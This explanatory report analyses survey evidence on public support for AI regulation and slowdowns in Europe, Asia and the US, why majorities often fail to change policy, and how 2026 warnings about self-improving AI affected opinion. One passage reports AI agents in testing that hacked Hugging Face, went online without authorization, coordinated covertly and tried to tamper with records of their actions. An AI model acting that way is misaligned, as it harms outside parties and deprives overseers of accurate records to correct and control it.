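Most people in seven EU countries favour effective AI regulation even if it slows development. YouGov's *Where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence* reports a survey from autumn 2025 in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain. In each country, between 55% and 73% thought it more important for governments to have effective regulations, "even if this slows down the development of AI". Only 11% to 20% thought it more important that companies could develop AI freely. Those who chose regulation would accept a slowdown, but YouGov did not ask whether they wanted one for its own sake.

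People in the same seven countries do not reject AI either. Almost half had used it for leisure or personal activities, and the share was 64% in the Netherlands (Euronews, 2025).

Support is higher when the survey question doesn't include a tradeoff. HTN, a health-technology news site, reports that 80% of EU citizens favor careful regulation of AI and 15% favor development without restrictions. The numbers appear to come from the Digital Decade Eurobarometer, an annual European Commission survey of opinion on digital policy. Because that question includes no tradeoff, YouGov's 55% to 73% is a better estimate of how many Europeans would still want rules if they had to give something up.

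Support for rules creates pressure on a government only if people think the present rules fall short. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a study of 47 countries, therefore measures separately whether people think regulation is needed and whether they think existing law is adequate. A German who thinks the EU's AI law is adequate may strongly favor regulation without pressing politicians for more.

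Many Europeans have no settled view of AI. In a nine-country survey by an organization called Mandate, half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, 41% to 45% were neutral or didn't know. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes the result as a demand for rules rather than bans.

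Comparing POLITICO's poll with Mandate's survey suggests that support for a pause may not be firm. At least 75% of French and German respondents in POLITICO's poll took a side on the pause, but at most 59% in Mandate's survey had a positive or negative view of AI. If the two samples are comparable, at least 16% of adults took a side without such a view. Some of them may reasonably think that AI's benefits and harms balance and that a pause is still prudent, but others were probably guessing.

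### Asia and other large countries

The best evidence from outside the West is about people's feelings. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries in Asia, Africa, the Americas, Europe and the Middle East. In spring 2025, Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned, more excited, or equally both. Across the 25 countries, a median of 34% were mainly concerned, 42% felt both equally and 16% were mainly excited, according to the report's chapter *Concern and excitement about AI*. About half were mainly concerned in the US, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. The lowest shares were 16% in South Korea and 19% in India, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

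The AI Monitor, a yearly survey by the polling firm Ipsos, shows a similar pattern. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, reports that people in Asia and Latin America were more likely than others to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI. In Japan, 47% were excited about products and services that use AI and 31% were anxious, according to PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026). In Britain, 29% were excited and 62% were nervous, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. Ipsos notes that the same person often feels both.

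Opinion in these surveys was becoming more favorable before 2026. In Ipsos surveys of 26 countries, the average share of people who thought AI products and services offer more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in 2022 to 55% in 2024. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), shows that opinion became more positive in many countries between 2022 and 2025, but not in all.

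Online surveys probably make the public look keener on AI than it is wherever many people have little internet access, which may affect results from poorer countries. These surveys leave out people who are rarely on the internet, and Pew found that these people are more likely to be mainly concerned about AI. In late 2025, Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries, including India and Brazil, for a survey paid for by Google, which sells AI.

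In the 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, the highest share in any country surveyed, compared with 36% in the Netherlands. These figures come from *Ipsos longitudinal data* (2026), a private research log that quotes an earlier edition of Stanford's index. Someone who likes a translation app could agree that AI products do more good than harm and still fear superintelligence, or have no opinion on it.

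Chinese respondents may also hold back criticism of AI. Their government promotes AI as a national goal, so criticizing the technology can look like criticizing official policy, and they may not trust a pollster's promise of anonymity.

Researchers can check for this with a list experiment. They show half the sample four harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. The other half sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "The government should slow the development of AI". If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement, although nobody has revealed their own answer. If only 20% agree when asked openly, fear of speaking out hides about half of the support. Without such a check, nobody can tell how much of the 83% is caution rather than enthusiasm. But censorship is unlikely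 to be the whole explanation, because Indians and South Koreans can criticize their governments far more freely and few of them are mainly concerned about AI.

### Do richer countries worry more?

Concern about AI seems more closely tied to being a Western country than to being a rich one. Europe and North America are richer than most of the world and more nervous about AI, but South Korea is also rich and had the lowest concern in Pew's survey. Japan is rich too, and its people are more excited than anxious. Brazil is much poorer than Australia, yet about half of the people in each are mainly concerned, though Brazil doesn't fit neatly into a Western pattern either.

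The most common explanation, exposure to job loss, may account for much of the worry in Britain, but it does not explain why Britain differs from Japan. Rich countries have more office work, which current AI does best, and in all six countries of the POLITICO poll, people were more likely to expect AI to destroy jobs than to create them. But South Korea and Japan also have many office workers. Pew also found more concern among older adults, many of whom are retired.

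Hopes of economic growth fit the evidence better. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that, in a 30-country edition of the Monitor, the countries most excited about AI tended to be those most convinced that it would help their economies, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia. The same link appears inside Europe, where Spaniards were the most optimistic of YouGov's seven publics about AI's effect on both society and the economy, and the French were the most pessimistic on both. Still, expecting growth could be a result of liking AI instead of a cause, since people who are impressed by the technology will probably predict that it helps the economy.

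Trust in government raises the same difficulty. Pew found that people who trust their own government to regulate AI tend to be more enthusiastic about it, and 54% of respondents in the 30-country Ipsos survey had such trust. People who believe officials will catch the dangers have less reason to worry, but people who see few dangers may also trust officials more because the task looks easy.

Differences in awareness make it harder to explain why concern about AI varies between countries. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* finds that people in richer countries have heard more about AI, and people are unlikely to worry about a technology they have barely heard of. Within countries, though, people who have less education or use the internet less are more concerned, so a pattern between countries may not hold among the people in them. Comparing national averages also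 can't isolate one cause, because the 25 or 30 countries differ in income, age, economic growth and trust.

Feelings about AI may also be a poor guide to views on slowing it. In YouGov's survey, 50% of Spaniards and 31% of the French expected AI to have a positive effect on society, a gap of 19 points. When POLITICO asked about a pause less than a year later, the two countries differed by at most 5.7 points. If optimism made so little difference in Spain, low concern in India or South Korea is weak evidence that people there would oppose a slowdown.

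## Why does majority support often fail to move governments?

Governments follow public opinion much of the time, most reliably when many voters care about the issue, but they often change nothing even when a large majority wants change. Before the November 2026 election, most Americans wanted AI slowed, but few ranked it among their main concerns, so politicians could disappoint them with little risk of losing votes.

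### How often policy follows opinion

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro's *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983) examined 357 cases between 1935 and 1979 in which Americans' answers to a repeated poll question had changed significantly. Over roughly the following year, policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of the cases, moved in the opposite direction in 22%, and did not move in 33%. When policy did change, it followed opinion about two times in three. Agreement was more common after large, lasting changes of opinion on salient issues. Opinion on the pace of AI has hardly changed since 2023, so a legislator who ignored it then has had no such shift to respond to.

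Paul Burstein (2003), in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*, reviewed 30 studies and concluded that opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the tests, and that the effect was stronger on more salient issues. The three-quarters figure is probably too high for less salient issues, because pollsters mostly ask about subjects already in the news.

Public opinion can affect policy without the majority getting what it wants. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012), in *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, estimated support for 39 policies in each US state. The more people in a state wanted a policy, the likelier the state was to have it, yet state policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. For example, if every state adopted a policy only once 70% of its residents wanted it, the states with the policy would be those where support was highest, but a 65%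 majority would never get its way. Lax and Phillips found a smaller mismatch on salient issues.

### Whose preferences count

Majorities may also lose because politicians listen more to affluent people and interest groups. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 survey questions about policy changes proposed from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the federal government made each change within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income, and recorded the positions of powerful interest groups. They then used a regression to estimate each group's influence while holding the others constant. Affluent people and interest groups had substantial influence, while middle-income people had almost none.

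Critics mainly object that the affluent and the middle class usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir 2015) ran the regression method on simulated data and found that it could badly underestimate the middle's influence. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien 2017) counted outcomes instead. Majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the proposals, and on those the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Gilens has answered that people who win only when the rich agree with them have no influence of their own. That is a fair point about democracy, but for predicting policy, the counts suggest that income matters less than the regression implied.

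Another of Gilens and Page's findings matters more for AI, and critics mostly don't dispute it. Proposals for change often fail, whoever supports them. Even when 80% of the public favored a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time. Inaction favors frontier AI developers because slowing them requires a new law, but it favors opponents of a data center because the project usually needs a permit.

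### Caring enough to vote on it

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Philip Converse (1964) compared the same Americans' answers to the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Only about 13 in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, and chance would have produced 10 in 20. On one question, about leaving housing and electric power to private business, the answers were consistent with fewer than a fifth of people holding a real, stable opinion and the rest answering as if at random. Converse concluded that each issue has its own "issue public" of people with real opinions on it, and that its members may have no real opinion on other issues.

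In *Government Policy and Citizen Passion* (1990), Jon Krosnick identified an "issue public", the people who care strongly about an issue, by asking people how important the issue is to them personally. People who call an issue very important change their minds about it less and give it more weight when they choose between candidates. Most people belong to only a few issue publics, so an issue on which 65% agree can have a smaller issue public than one on which the country splits evenly.

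### Background checks on gun buyers

Background checks on private gun sales are the standard American example of a policy that a huge majority supports but that has not become federal law. Since the 1990s, licensed dealers have had to check whether the law bars a buyer from owning a gun, but unlicensed private sellers generally have not. For more than a decade, pollsters have found that well over 80% of Americans want checks on private sales too. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, Senators Joe Manchin and Pat Toomey proposed checks for sales at gun shows and online. In April 2013 the Senate voted 54 to 46 in favor, six votes short of the 60 that its rules required. The House passed broader bills in 2019 and 2021, but the Senate never voted on them.

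The Senate's rules are a veto point, but they don't explain why senators felt safe voting no. A hypothetical example shows how they could. Suppose 90% of voters want the checks and 1% of them choose their candidate based on the issue, while 10% oppose the checks and 20% of them choose that way. Single-issue voters who support the checks then make up 0.9% of the electorate and those who oppose them make up 2%, so a senator who counts votes will side with the opponents.

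Some of the majority's support is also weaker than polls suggest. In 2016, Maine voters rejected a referendum on background checks for private gun sales by about 52% to 48%, and Nevada voters approved a similar one by less than a point. Support for an AI slowdown will probably fall in the same way once opponents run advertisements about cost and China.

High salience can get a law passed. In June 2022, a few weeks after the shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, 55% of voters told Gallup that gun policy was extremely important to their vote, level with the economy at the top of the list. Congress passed a gun law that same month, its first major one in nearly thirty years. The law tightened checks on buyers under 21 and gave states money for other measures, but it did not require checks on all private sales. The surge in salience forced Congress to act, but the senators whose votes the bill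 needed decided what it contained.

### How many votes an issue can move

An issue changes someone's vote only if that person finds it decisive, sees a difference between the candidates on it, and would otherwise have voted the other way. The share of voters who switch is therefore

switchers = decisive × sees a difference × would otherwise vote the other way.

Suppose 2% of voters find AI decisive, half of them see a difference between the candidates on AI, and a quarter of those would otherwise have chosen the other candidate. Then 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25% of voters switch. If 23% find AI decisive and the other two figures stay the same, 2.9% switch. All of these inputs are assumptions for illustration. Each switcher takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap between the candidates changes by twice the share who switch, which is half a point in the first case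 and nearly six points in the second.

Voters who switch in the other direction reduce this gain. If another 5% of voters want AI to go faster and find that decisive, then at the same rates 0.6% switch away from the cautious candidate, whose net gain falls from 2.9% to about 2.3%. The calculation also leaves out people who vote only because of the issue. Each of them adds one vote to the gap, while a switcher adds two.

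Because the three shares multiply, the issue moves few votes if any one of them is low. Even if 23% find AI decisive, only 0.6% switch when the candidates sound so alike that just a tenth of those voters see a difference. The last share was probably small in 2026 as well. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 44% of registered voters saw their vote as one against President Trump. Few of them would have backed a Republican anyway, so a Democrat could gain little by winning them over on AI.

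### How much weight voters gave AI before the election

The strictest measure of salience is an open-ended question, like the one Gallup asks Americans each month about the most important problem facing the country. In 2023, when most people already wanted AI slowed, fewer than 1% named AI, according to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a summary of 28 surveys.

The figure had not visibly risen by the summer of 2026. Gallup doesn't list AI separately, and the nearest category is "advancement of computers/technology". Its monthly table (Gallup, 2026) puts this category at 1% in April and below 0.5%, or fewer than six people in a sample of 1,200, in every other month from January to July. By comparison, 28% named the government or poor leadership in July. A few answers about AI may be counted under unemployment or in the 4% of miscellaneous answers, but there can't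 be many. Gallup finished its July interviews on the 19th, before most of the summer's news about AI agents breaking into companies' systems.

Gallup asked again from November 4 to 19, after the election. About 20% named inflation or the cost of living, 16% the economy in general and 3% fuel prices, according to UA.News' *Задоволеність ситуацією у США впала до 18%*. The report gives no figure for AI, perhaps because it was too small to mention or didn't interest the journalist.

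But the open question asks people what troubles them most, so it will miss a small issue public whose members also worry about inflation. Guns never reached 0.5% in those seven months either, yet few politicians would conclude that gun owners ignore the issue when they vote.

Pollsters get much higher figures for AI when they read out a list of issues:

| Poll | Question | AI | Highest item |
|---|---|---|---|
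| Gallup, 2023, in AI Impacts | Most important problem, open question | Under 1% | – |
| Gallup, Jan–July 2026 | Most important problem, open question | Technology: under 0.5%, except 1% in April | Government: 28% in July |
| Pew, Sept 28–Oct 4, 2026, in Hartig | Very important to vote | 44% | Economy: 84% |
| AP-NORC, Oct 8–12, 2026, in EconoTimes | Among the most important issues for vote | 35% | Economy: 85% |
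| Gallup, Oct 1–19, 2026, in EconoTimes and UA.News | Extremely important to vote | Data-center construction: 30% | Economy and healthcare: 50% each |

*Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports a Pew poll of 3,917 registered voters in which AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, one point behind gun policy. With a sample that size, the two are effectively tied. By that measure, AI had become about as salient as gun policy, on which a majority of well over 80% has failed to move the government for more than a decade.

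The share of people who call AI one of the most important issues doesn't measure how many would decide their vote on it. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults in which 85% named the economy as one of the most important issues, 84% the cost of living, 69% healthcare, 64% the Iran war and 35% AI. Those figures add up to 337%, so the average respondent named at least three issues. Most people who named AI must have named several others, and when their issues pointed to different candidates, AI would rarely have come first.

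Being concerned about an issue is an even weaker sign that people prioritize it. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) reports that half of adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, slightly more than the 48% very concerned about people being unable to find work. But AI was competing for attention with the war with Iran and with gas and energy prices, which 74% were very concerned about, up from 43% in January, before the war.

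Data centers are a better candidate for an issue public. In the spring, seven in ten Americans told Gallup they opposed an AI data center in their area, and 48% strongly opposed one (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). But most respondents were probably imagining a center that nobody had proposed, and strongly opposing a hypothetical building takes little commitment. In October, 30% of registered voters told Gallup that data-center construction was extremely important to their vote, one point above climate change, which ranked lowest of the 11 issues (UA.News, *Gallup names top concerns of US voters ahead of elections*). Still, 30% of voters could decide a county election if they live where companies want to build.

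Electoral pressure depends on which issues politicians expect to matter to voters. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey, senior congressional staff picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in November. Of these staffers, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6% chose AI or data centers, with almost no difference between the parties.

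### Attention fades, and laws need good timing

Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) describes the "issue-attention cycle". For years, only experts notice a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which at first believes the problem can be solved without much sacrifice. People gradually learn what a solution would cost and who benefits from the problem. They lose interest, and another issue takes its place.

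Public concern about terrorism followed this course in the United States. A month after the attacks of September 11, 2001, 46% of Americans named terrorism as their top concern, and in August 2026 fewer than 1% did, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). Downs added that institutions created during the alarm usually outlast it. The Department of Homeland Security, which Congress set up in 2002, still exists. On this view, campaigners for an AI slowdown need a lasting agency or law more than lasting alarm.

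John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why alarm often leads to no new policy. A policy passes when three things coincide: officials see a problem, somebody has a workable proposal ready, and the political mood and the people in office favor it. Kingdon called such a moment a window, and windows close quickly. After Sandy Hook, officials saw the problem and senators had a proposal within four months, but it fell six votes short in the Senate. An AI incident will produce a law only if a bill that enough legislators can accept already exists and the president doesn't veto it. In the autumn of 2026 Trump opposed a slowdown, so even a shocking incident might have had less chance of producing a law.

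### The thermostat

A law can itself weaken the demand for more law. Christopher Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat only while a room is colder than its setting. His model is

relative preference = preferred level of policy − current level of policy.

Pollsters can rarely measure the preferred level, because few people can say how many dollars the country should spend on defense. They can ask whether the government is doing too little or too much, which measures the relative preference, the gap between what people want and what the government does. When the government does more, the gap shrinks and fewer people say "too little", even if nobody has changed their mind about what they want. Wlezien tested the model on federal spending. The pattern is clear for defense, where a majority of Americans wanted more spending in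 1980 but only a small minority did after a few years of President Reagan's military build-up.

Suppose people's preferred levels of AI regulation lie on a scale from 0 to 10 and the current level is 2. Of every 100 people, 35 prefer 2 or less, 40 prefer 3 to 5, and 25 prefer 6 or more, so 65 will tell a pollster that the government does too little. Congress then passes a modest law that raises the level to 5. The 40 are satisfied or think the law goes slightly too far, and only 25 still say "too little". Support for more regulation has fallen from 65% to 25%, although nobody's preferred level has changed.

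Campaigners can read this as a warning that a weak law may satisfy the moderate majority and leave the people who want a slowdown without allies. A voluntary promise by companies might have the same effect if the public mistakes it for regulation. But in a working democracy, demand should also fall after a good law, and an opponent of a pause could say that the 40 never wanted one.

Between June and October 2022, after Congress passed a gun law following the Uvalde shooting, the share of voters calling gun policy extremely important fell by 17 points. The drop fits the thermostat model, but it also fits Downs's cycle, since the shooting was four months old by then. The Gallup figures can't distinguish between the two explanations, partly because they measure how important voters consider the issue rather than whether they want more policy.

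People who say AI development is "too fast" are also expressing a relative preference, for a slower pace than the present one. If development speeds up while people's preferred pace stays the same, more of them should say it is too fast. Yet the share who said so was about the same in September 2026 as in February, although AI had advanced a great deal in between. People may have grown used to a faster pace, or they may not have noticed the change.

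### Taking cues from leaders

Politicians also shape the opinions they are supposed to respond to. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller argued that people pick up arguments from the news, reject those they recognize as hostile to their own side, and answer a pollster with whatever comes to mind first. The best-informed citizens of both parties move together when leaders agree, but they move apart when leaders split because they know which side each argument comes from. Zaller showed this with the Vietnam War. Well-informed liberals and conservatives both supported the war while the country's leaders did, then divided over it once the leaders disagreed.

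*Follow the Leader?* (Lenz 2012) used surveys that interviewed the same people several times to test whether voters choose politicians for their policies. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security taxes in the stock market. Lenz found little sign that people who already liked the idea moved toward Bush when they learned his position. People who learned where the candidates stood mostly changed their own view to match the candidate they already preferred. Voters did respond to how well politicians performed, above all on the economy. A president might therefore lose more votes over an AI safety failure that people blame on him than over his position on a slowdown.

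If one party supports slowing AI development and the other opposes it, some of the second party's supporters will probably drop the idea, and the bipartisan majority will shrink. But those who still want a slowdown will then see a difference between the candidates, which is one of the conditions for an issue to change someone's vote. A smaller, partisan majority could therefore put more pressure on the government than the larger one has.

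By October 2026, AI already mattered more to Democratic voters than to Republican voters. Hartig reports that it was very important to the vote of 54% of those backing Democratic candidates for the House and 34% of those backing Republicans. Much of that gap may have nothing to do with AI. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, Saad (2026) found for Gallup that Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most issues that year. In Pew's poll, Democrats were also 17 points more likely to be extremely motivated to vote.

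## Does a warning about self-improving AI change what people think?

A warning about AI can raise people's estimate of the danger, at least for the duration of a survey. Americans heard many such warnings in the summer of 2026, but pollsters who asked the same question before and after found either no change or one too small to distinguish from chance. No published experiment seems to have tested a warning about recursive self-improvement by itself.

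### The warnings of July to September 2026

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, to get private information. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) recount in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on hacking exercises in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

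People inside the industry then added their own warnings. AI employees issued a letter on July 28. On September 12, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, briefed Congress. The Straits Times reports that a researcher publicly quit Anthropic in September over fears that AI might wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%.

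The paper by Chan and colleagues came out on September 28, according to *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026). Its 22 authors include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They argue that AI systems may do most AI research within a few years. A single leading company's computers could then run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

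Progress would then keep speeding up only if r, the returns to research effort, exceeded 1, so that growth in the AI workforce more than offset the growing difficulty of each new advance. Estimates from three fields of AI research center on values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held the work back, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

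The authors call this evidence preliminary. Shortages of computing power or data, tasks that are hard to automate, and months-long training runs could slow the process, and the authors think automation has not yet raised productivity enough to start it. Few members of the public will have read these caveats, and most who heard of the paper will have seen it as a headline about AI pioneers and an explosion.

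### Before and after

Comparing polls from different firms is a poor way to look for a change in opinion. In 2023, two pollsters asked Americans about the same statement, in which AI scientists and executives said that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the think tank Rethink Priorities, reports that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. YouGov found 70% agreement that July, as Kestin and Soares (2026) note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. That 11-point gap, on identical wording, is larger than most changes that a few weeks of news could cause.

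It is safer to compare answers to questions that the same pollster has repeated. The September Reuters/Ipsos poll appears in The Straits Times and the October one in CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. The margins in the last column are approximate and assume that each pollster's two samples were about the same size.

| Pollster | Question | Earlier | Later | Change | Margin on the change |
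|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI has a negative impact on society | 36% (Aug 2026) | 39% (Sept 17–20, 2026) | +3 | about 4 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, registered voters | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | about 62% (Aug 2025) | 62% (Sept 30–Oct 5, 2026) | about 0 | about 3 |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (Mar 2026) | 53% (Sept 2026) | −2 | about 5 |
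| Quinnipiac | Same question | 44% (Apr 2025) | 55% (Mar 2026) | +11 | about 5 |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (May 2026) | +8 | about 3 |

The three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll is within its margin of error. If opinion had not moved, two samples of this size would still differ by three points or more about one time in six. Reuters/Ipsos also reported that 39% was the highest share since it began asking in March, but if it had asked every month and opinion had stayed flat, September would still have been the highest one time in seven. The August poll was taken after the Hugging Face intrusion and the employees' letter, so the three-point rise leaves out any earlier change in opinion.

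Quinnipiac University Poll's comparison covers the whole summer. The share expecting harm fell slightly, a result Quinnipiac calls "little changed". But the question is about people's day-to-day lives, so it could miss a growing fear of superintelligence.

The large rise came earlier, between April 2025 and March 2026, when the share expecting more harm than good from AI rose 11 points, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll. Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, and the share expecting more good fell from 38% to 34%. In net terms, most of the increase therefore matches the fall in people with no opinion, though the totals don't show which individuals changed their answers.

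Gallup also found its increase before the warnings, in a survey conducted from May 4 to 11 (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). Gallup's longer series shows that worry about AI can also fall. The share of people who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, about where it started despite three years of rapid progress in AI. Among people aged 18 to 29, however, the share rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

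The Reuters/Ipsos question about control comes closest to what the warnings were about. In early October, about 62% of voters said that AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk, roughly the same share as in August 2025. Over those fourteen months, however, the share who thought the government should not use AI to determine the target of a military strike rose from 49% to 57%. Americans can evidently change their minds about AI in a year, though the war with Iran may have contributed to this change.

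These results don't rule out a small effect. The September rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll is compatible with a true change of −1 to +7 points, and Quinnipiac's result is compatible with a change of −7 to +3 points. A ten-point jump would have shown up in both polls.

### What Reuters/Ipsos found in September and October

The warnings did reach people. In the September poll of 1,277 adults, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Some were probably overstating how closely they had followed it, as people do when pollsters ask about the news. If the warnings could have influenced only that 69%, the three-point rise in negative views would mean a rise of about four points among them.

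The poll that found 55% in favor of slowing AI also found that 73% thought developing AI safely and responsibly was more important for the US than staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% thought the opposite. Seventy-three percent also worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Reuters/Ipsos reported no earlier results for these questions, so the poll cannot show that the companies' appeals created the support. Most Americans already preferred a slower pace in 2023.

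On the question about AI's impact, only 11% called it positive, and about half were unsure or did not answer. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported a poll in October in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, leaving almost nobody in the middle. The 57% is 18 points higher than the negative share on the impact question, a gap several times larger than the change September's news could have produced in either measure.

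The October Reuters/Ipsos poll is the first in the table to come after the intelligence-explosion paper. Ipsos interviewed 4,506 adults online, including 3,526 registered voters, and reported a margin of error of two points. Among the voters, 57% said the Trump administration had not taken AI risks seriously enough or at all, including a third of Republicans, and 54% said the same about Congress. Among Democrats, 80% supported stricter regulation, as did 61% of Republicans. Overall, 56% of voters supported limits on building data centers, including 43% of Republicans.

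Voters in the October poll agreed most about work. About 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 74% for competition from foreign workers, 73% for large corporations and 60% for illegal immigration.

### Hacking, jobs and the campaign

Even a clear rise in September would have had several possible causes. The warnings and the hacking incidents reached the public together, and the people giving the warnings used the incidents as evidence. Chan and colleagues, for example, cite the Hugging Face incident to show that AI systems may act outside their intended limits. A voter who became more worried after hearing both cannot easily tell which one caused the change, and neither can a pollster who interviewed her only once.

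Fear of losing jobs to AI is an older worry, and it grew over the same period as general pessimism about AI. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup's similar measure rose from 73% to 79% between 2025 and 2026. Since these increases came before the warnings and roughly matched the rise in negative views, fear for jobs explains the long-term trend at least as well as fear of superintelligence does.

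The ABC News poll, which used Ipsos's probability panel, gives some idea of what worried Americans in October. Asked about the growth of AI, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, and 54% that it would increase economic inequality. Human extinction came last at 33%. Hacking may have ranked first because it had just happened, but Americans might also have ranked it first two years earlier.

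The election campaign was another influence. CNA reports that candidates of both parties were urging a pause in data-center construction, so voters were also hearing about electricity bills and noise. President Trump was calling warnings about AI a "hoax". His supporters may have become less worried and his opponents more worried, which would have kept the national total flat even though the news had affected both groups. In the October poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, but there is no earlier reading to show whether the gap had widened.

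A pollster could separate some of these influences by interviewing the same people several times and recording what they had heard in between. If a warning happens to appear while a poll is under way, researchers can also compare people who answered just before it with similar people who answered just after. AP-NORC's poll doesn't allow this comparison because its interviews ran from September 24 to 28 and the intelligence-explosion paper came out on the last day, leaving too few interviews afterward. The cleanest method is to choose at random who receives the warning.

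### What experiments find

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the largest such study. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, all from the United States except 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in one newspaper's style so that the news would differ between groups in content but not tone.

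Participants who read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating was 0.28 higher than the control group's in the first experiment and 0.25 higher in the third, about as if one reader in four had moved up one step and the rest had not moved. On a scale from 1 to 10, the increase was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, which mixes two judgments, as Hoes and Gilardi acknowledge.

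The three experiments tested a common complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI does now, and showed no consistent sign of it. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whatever they had read. In one experiment, existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 on the 10-point scale. That result was just short of significance after correction, and the next experiment did not reproduce it.

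*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which draws on survey data from five countries, argues that campaigns should begin with everyday concerns such as jobs, relationships and mental health, because these are better at getting people to act. Hoes and Gilardi's participants did worry more about present harms than about catastrophic risks, but the catastrophic headlines did not reliably reduce that worry, so a campaign could probably raise both.

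Kestin and Soares conducted their study at a public event at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed the argument with Kestin for about 35 minutes and took questions. The audience answered the same anonymous survey before and after. It included a question about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

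Among the 89 people whose two answers the researchers could match, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. This exaggerates the change, because respondents chose from brackets up to 20 points wide and the median moved up by one bracket. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. People who had heard little about the subject before changed their estimates most, by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them, but ten people are too few to prove anything.

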